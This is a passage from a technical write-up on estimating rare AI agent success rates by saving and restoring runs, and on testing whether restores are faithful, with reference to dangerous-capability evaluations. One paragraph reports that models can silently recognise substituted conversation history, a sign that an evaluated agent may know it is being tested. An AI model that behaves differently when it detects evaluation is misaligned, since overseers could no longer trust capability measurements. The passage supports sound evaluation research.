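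When clones compete for one quota, adding clones pushes the estimate further below the true success rate, because the evaluator divides the same few successes by a larger number of clones.

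## Checking restarted runs against uninterrupted ones

An evaluator can often work out the direction of a restore error from how the fault works, but measuring its size requires comparing restarted runs with uninterrupted ones. Some early comparisons come from work on dangerous capabilities, where evaluators were already restarting agents partway through tasks in 2024.

### Milestone evaluations

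Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided each task into subtasks that the agent had to complete in order, measured its success rate on each, and combined the rates into an estimate for the whole task. Milestones work like fixed levels, but this method copies no runs. Every attempt at a milestone starts from a human-written solution to the earlier subtasks. The evaluation that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed used this method.

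The restore ratio at a milestone is then the value of the human-written state divided by the average value of the states the agent would have reached by itself. In the grading-server example, the ratio is 1.59 if the person leaves four submissions and 0.41 if they leave one. The attempts all start from the same prepared state, so we cannot tell from them whether the ratio is above or below 1.

A human-written start may help the agent by giving it tidier code and a history without dead ends. It may also hurt, because the agent lacks the hidden reasoning it would have built up itself. The agent may also recognise that it did not write the history. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which text from another source replaced one of the assistant's messages. Several models could pick out the replacement when asked. The best, Claude Opus 4.6,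 scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, so an agent may have recognised that a history isn't its own even if it doesn't say so.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, came closer to splitting by restarting from the model's own successful runs. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo on ten tasks, mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. For each task they made 100 full runs and took 100 samples per milestone.

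They graded the full runs in two ways. With milestones enforced, a run counted only if it submitted the correct value for every milestone in the right order. With outcome grading, only the final answer mattered. These are four of the ten tasks:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs, milestones enforced | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 20% | 25% |
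| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |

With milestones enforced, the rate from full runs fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. Both figures count the same kind of success, so they can differ only by chance or because restarting changed how likely the agent was to succeed. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the restarts were fairly faithful, but imprecise evidence. With a hundred full runs, a rate of 46% has an error of about five percentage points, so a restore ratio of 0.9 would be hard to notice. Eight of the ten milestone estimates were below the rates from full runs. If each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least eight would be too low about one time in 18, so this is at most a hint that restarting made the agent slightly worse.

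The exception was the agent script task, in which the agent modifies a program, runs it, and modifies it again based on the output. The 1% success rate from full runs rests on a single success. Only seven runs passed the first milestone, so every attempt at the second started from one of their seven solutions, which the researchers thought were poor. When they restarted the second stage from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, roughly forty times the previous estimate.

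The restore may also have been faulty. Højmark and colleagues describe saving the text of the run and the number of messages it has left, but they don't mention saving files. If the restarted agent had the original program on its machine instead of the modified one, its files would not have matched its history.

When only the final answer counted, the rate from full runs was above the interval for seven of the ten tasks. This comparison mainly tests the choice of milestones. In the scavenger hunt, 79% of full runs found the answer, but only 46% completed every milestone in order. The other successes skipped milestones, so they would be missed even if every restore were perfect. They account for 33 points of the gap between 79% and the 39.2% estimated from restarted runs. Restarting and chance account for the remaining seven or so.

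### What researchers have tried since

Højmark and colleagues recommended that evaluators borrow from the literature on rare-event sampling. Much of the work that followed, such as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, has no agent state to restore. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method related to splitting to estimate how often random prompts cause extremely long or repetitive replies. It uses as few as 200 evaluations, each of which is a single response.

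*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated a model's per-step success rate in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle by testing a random subset of the steps. This is easy because anyone can calculate the correct position of the disks at any step. According to the paper, the estimate may be harder to obtain for other problems.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents together with their machines to find where failed runs had gone wrong. They restarted each run from many intermediate states and measured how often the agent then succeeded. They rebuilt each state by replay, compared every output and the changed files with the record, and allowed the agent only as many steps as the original run had left.

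The check compared restarts with ordinary runs only at step 0, before there was any progress to restore. For each of five failed runs, eight new attempts showed no significant difference from eight ordinary runs of the same task. But the test had little chance of detecting a difference with so few runs. On two of the tasks, four of the eight ordinary runs had succeeded, and the difference would not have been significant even if all eight new attempts had failed.

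Shen and colleagues successfully replayed 70 of 94 runs and dropped the other 24, whose programs had printed values that change between executions. Exclusions like these could seriously bias a splitting estimate. If the dropped runs had ten times the others' chance of success, the estimate would be about 30% of the true rate.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, compared runs restored mid-task with uninterrupted ones. They replaced the model with a script that followed the known solution, and made tools fail at random 5% or 20% of the time. The five copies restored from each of 24 states always agreed with one another, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The snapshots left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so all five copies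 restarted the sequence at the same wrong place. Saving that position removed every difference.

An evaluator who compared the clones only with each other would have missed this fault. Comparing success rates would have missed it too, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp's script retried failed tools until they worked, so its final result never differed. Splitting, however, needs only the right distribution of outcomes, not an exact repeat. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend testing whichever of the two the conclusion depends on.

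An evaluator should first run the less demanding checks, which compare outputs or files. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copying back saved database files had no effect because the software kept using the version in memory. The software reported no error, and they found the problem only by comparing the restored data with the saved data.

However, such checks can miss a difference that determines whether the run can succeed. *Trace2Eval* (2026) replays recorded tool calls in a rebuilt environment and averages scores for how well the results match. If 99 of 100 calls match perfectly but the tool needed for success is missing, the average can still be 0.99. The result of a check also depends on what the evaluator compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), a gap of 26 cases under a strict comparison shrank to four, plus one unmeasured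 case, when the comparison covered the database and the test result.

### A direct test at each level

To measure the restore ratio at a level, the evaluator needs two groups of runs that reach that level in the same mix of states. The evaluator lets one group continue uninterrupted and saves and restores the other exactly as in the splitting experiment, including the usual wait in storage. The restored group's success rate divided by the uninterrupted group's success rate estimates the restore ratio.

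The simplest way to match the restarted and uninterrupted groups is to save each run when it reaches the level, let the original continue, and start one clone from the saved copy. Each pair then shares the same history up to the save, which reduces the noise. This works only if saving does not disturb the original and the two runs do not affect each other, for instance by sharing an account on the grading server. Otherwise, the evaluator should toss a coin for each run that reaches the level to decide whether it continues uninterrupted or is saved and restored.

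From the second level onwards, both groups should consist of clones, because the restore-ratio identity uses the states in which clones arrive. At the second level, the uninterrupted group consists of the clones that continue through it without another restore.

If the two success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

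The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Each group needs about 430 runs to tell 5% from 10%. The grading-server example has similar rates: clones succeed 4.9% of the time if the quota is right and 9.6% if each clone gets a new account.

A test that finds no difference does not prove that the restore is faithful. Suppose 43 of 430 runs succeed in each group. The estimated restore ratio is 1, but its 95% interval is about 0.67 to 1.49. To get an upper bound on the agent's success rate, an evaluator should divide the splitting experiment's upper confidence limit by 0.67, the lower end of that interval. If each limit has 97.5% confidence, the resulting bound has at least 95%. If independent tests at four levels all gave this result, the lower limit for the product of the ratios would be about 0.45, and dividing by it would more than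 double the bound.

Such tests need large samples. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have planned, but not run, a larger experiment with 288 pairs of restored states and three repetitions, which they expect to detect differences of 8 to 10 percentage points. Showing that two groups agree to within five points would take about 1,500 effectively independent pairs.

### Why the test fails when success is rare

The uninterrupted group at the first level consists of plain runs, so the test takes as much computation as the plain repetition that splitting was meant to avoid. In the grading-server example, 1% of runs reach the level, so the evaluator would need 43,000 runs from the start for 430 to reach it uninterrupted. About 21 of them would succeed, which is enough to estimate the agent's success rate directly, with a typical error of 22%. An evaluator who can do that many runs hardly needs splitting.

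The problem is worse at an early level of a harder task. If the average value there is 0.0001, distinguishing it from 0.0002 takes about 235,000 runs per group. If restoring leaves the value unchanged, 430 runs per group have a 92% chance of producing no success in either group. The groups would then agree, but they would probably also agree if the restore had made success impossible.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of uninformative agreement in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, when they restarted 12 failed runs with three recovery strategies. They measured how often two independent sets of attempts picked the same best strategy, counting ties. For GPT-5.6 Luna, with one attempt per strategy, the sets agreed 85.4% of the time, but in every case of agreement all the attempts had failed. The chosen strategies succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts.

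The test needs fewer runs if the evaluator measures how many reach the next level instead of how many finally succeed. If one run in ten normally reaches the next level, a few hundred runs per group will reveal a large error. But this misses faults that only matter later, such as a lost database connection that the agent doesn't need until after it reaches the next level. Following both groups through two or three levels catches more of these faults but takes more computation.

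Even then, the test may miss a fault that affects only a few valuable states. If all the successes come from the one run in 1,000 that has an open connection, a group of 430 runs has a 65% chance of containing no such run.

### Testing on an easier version

The evaluator can also test the whole procedure on an easier version of the task, where plain runs succeed often enough to measure the success rate directly. The easier version should keep the same machines, tools, levels and waiting times. The evaluator estimates its success rate by splitting and by plain repetition, then checks whether the two estimates agree.

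Testing on an easier task can reveal a fault without showing how large its effect is on the real task. Suppose the evaluator makes the grading-server task easier by raising each submission's chance of passing from 0.02 to 0.5. Giving every clone a new account now multiplies the estimate by only 1.35, compared with 1.97 on the original task, because extra submissions matter less when the first one is more likely to pass. If the chance is 0.9, the factor is 1.05, which few experiments could detect. The evaluator should therefore make the task only as easy as the budget requires, and should not use the measured ratio to correct the estimate for the real task. Testing at two or three difficulties shows whether the error grows as success becomes rarer.

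The easier version must also depend on the same parts of the setup that a restore could break. If a hint lets the agent succeed without the database, the test cannot detect a restore that breaks the database connection.

To check that the environment's part of the state is restored correctly, the evaluator can replace the model with a script that makes random choices with known probabilities. Without model calls, the evaluator may be able to do hundreds of thousands of runs, enough to check a success rate like the grading server's one in 2,050. This test cannot detect missing reasoning or a bad summary, because the script has no context to lose.

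Planting a fault deliberately shows whether the test can detect it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp altered single fields in saved states, and their comparison of snapshots caught all 45 changes. But by design, the comparison could not detect changes to anything the snapshot left out, such as the position in the random sequence. A better trial would damage something outside the snapshot, for example by stopping a background program before the clone continues.

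### Choosing how to restore

The evaluator can avoid some faults by branching only between turns and only when no program is running, as under SPROUT's rules. Any ban on background programs has to apply to every run from the start.

Another option is to interrupt every run in the same way. Whenever a run reaches a level, the evaluator stops it, saves it and continues only from a restored copy. The evaluator also restores the plain baseline runs once at each level, after a similar wait. If restoring drops some of the agent's reasoning, it does so in both groups. Splitting then gives an unbiased estimate of the baseline's success rate, provided the clones do not affect one another.

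*The Replay Gap* (2026) uses this kind of control to study what happens when a different model takes over partway through a run. It rebuilds the environment by replay for both the branches that switch models and those that do not, so any effect of the replay is present in both. The replays produced only one mismatched return code in 11,702 actions.

Restoring every run makes comparisons fair, but the estimate then applies to an agent that is interrupted at every level. If every restore breaks a connection the agent needs, the baseline and the splitting estimate will both be zero, while the agent people use may still succeed. This method is therefore good for checking the splitting procedure or comparing two models, but it does not by itself give an upper bound on the uninterrupted agent's success rate.

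To get an upper bound, the evaluator can deliberately give each clone better conditions than the original run had at that point, such as a full quota of submissions, a new time allowance and a renewed login. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* gives some support for accepting an upward bias. It tested several estimators against known probabilities, and the most accurate one depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates. With a heavy penalty, a method that tended to overestimate could beat a less biased one.

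### Why generous restores give an upper bound on average

Suppose the levels are fixed, every successful run passes all of them, the clones do not affect one another, and no restore lowers the value of a state. If restoring is random, the last condition means that the states it can produce from x have an average value of at least v_k(x), the value of x at level k. Let u_k(x) be the probability that a run succeeds if it reaches level k in state x and is restored there and at every later level.

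1. At the last level, the run has already succeeded, so u and v are both 1.
2. Suppose u is at least v in every state at level k + 1, and consider a run that the evaluator has just restored to state y at level k. It continues under the ordinary rules, and if it reaches level k + 1, its chance of success there is at least that of an uninterrupted run. It therefore succeeds with probability at least v_k(y).
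3. By assumption, the average of v_k(y) over the possible restored states is at least v_k(x). So u_k(x) is at least v_k(x).
4. Repeating this back to the first level shows that an agent that goes through every restore succeeds at least as often as the real one. The expected estimate equals the success rate of the agent that goes through every restore, so it is at least the true rate.

This guarantee applies only to the average. Most individual estimates can still be too low, so the evaluator also needs an upper confidence limit that allows for this.

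The condition is also hard to verify. Extra resources usually help, but a language model may use them badly. An agent that has been saving its last submission might waste several if it finds it has five. It might also become suspicious because the server's count contradicts its own notes. A little evidence suggests that extra steps, at least, do no harm. Shen and colleagues repeated their measurements on ten failed runs, giving the agent its full step budget at each restart instead of the steps remaining. The largest drop in its chance of success came later than before in four runs and earlier in none.

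A human-written start replaces every state in which runs arrive, so it meets the condition only if it is at least as good as the best of those states. Even a tidy solution may fall short if one run in 1,000 arrives with a password that the human author never found.

Being generous at many levels can also make the bound too high to be useful, because restore ratios multiply. It is better to be generous only with the parts of the state that the evaluator cannot restore exactly.

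### What to disclose

Readers can judge an estimate from restarted runs only if they know how the evaluator made the restarts. A report should give:

- the levels, when the evaluator chose them, and whether a run could succeed without passing them all;
- which parts of the context, the environment and any outside services the evaluator copied, rebuilt, drew afresh or left alone, and whether the saved parts came from the same moment;
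- the model and harness versions, the model settings, and any limits on turns, tokens or time, including how much of each limit a clone received;
- how long runs waited in storage, how many clones ran at once, and what they shared;
- the number of runs that reached each level, the number of clones, and how many different first-level runs the final successes descended from;
- every attempted restore, including those that failed, and how the evaluator counted them. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), for example, states that it retried a failed replay up to three times and excluded the cases where replay still failed;
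- the results of any comparison with uninterrupted runs, with confidence intervals, the levels and task version tested, and whether the test caught a planted fault;
- the known differences between clones and their parents, the likely direction of each error, and any correction to the upper limit;
- the result of every repetition of the whole procedure, including those that gave zero.
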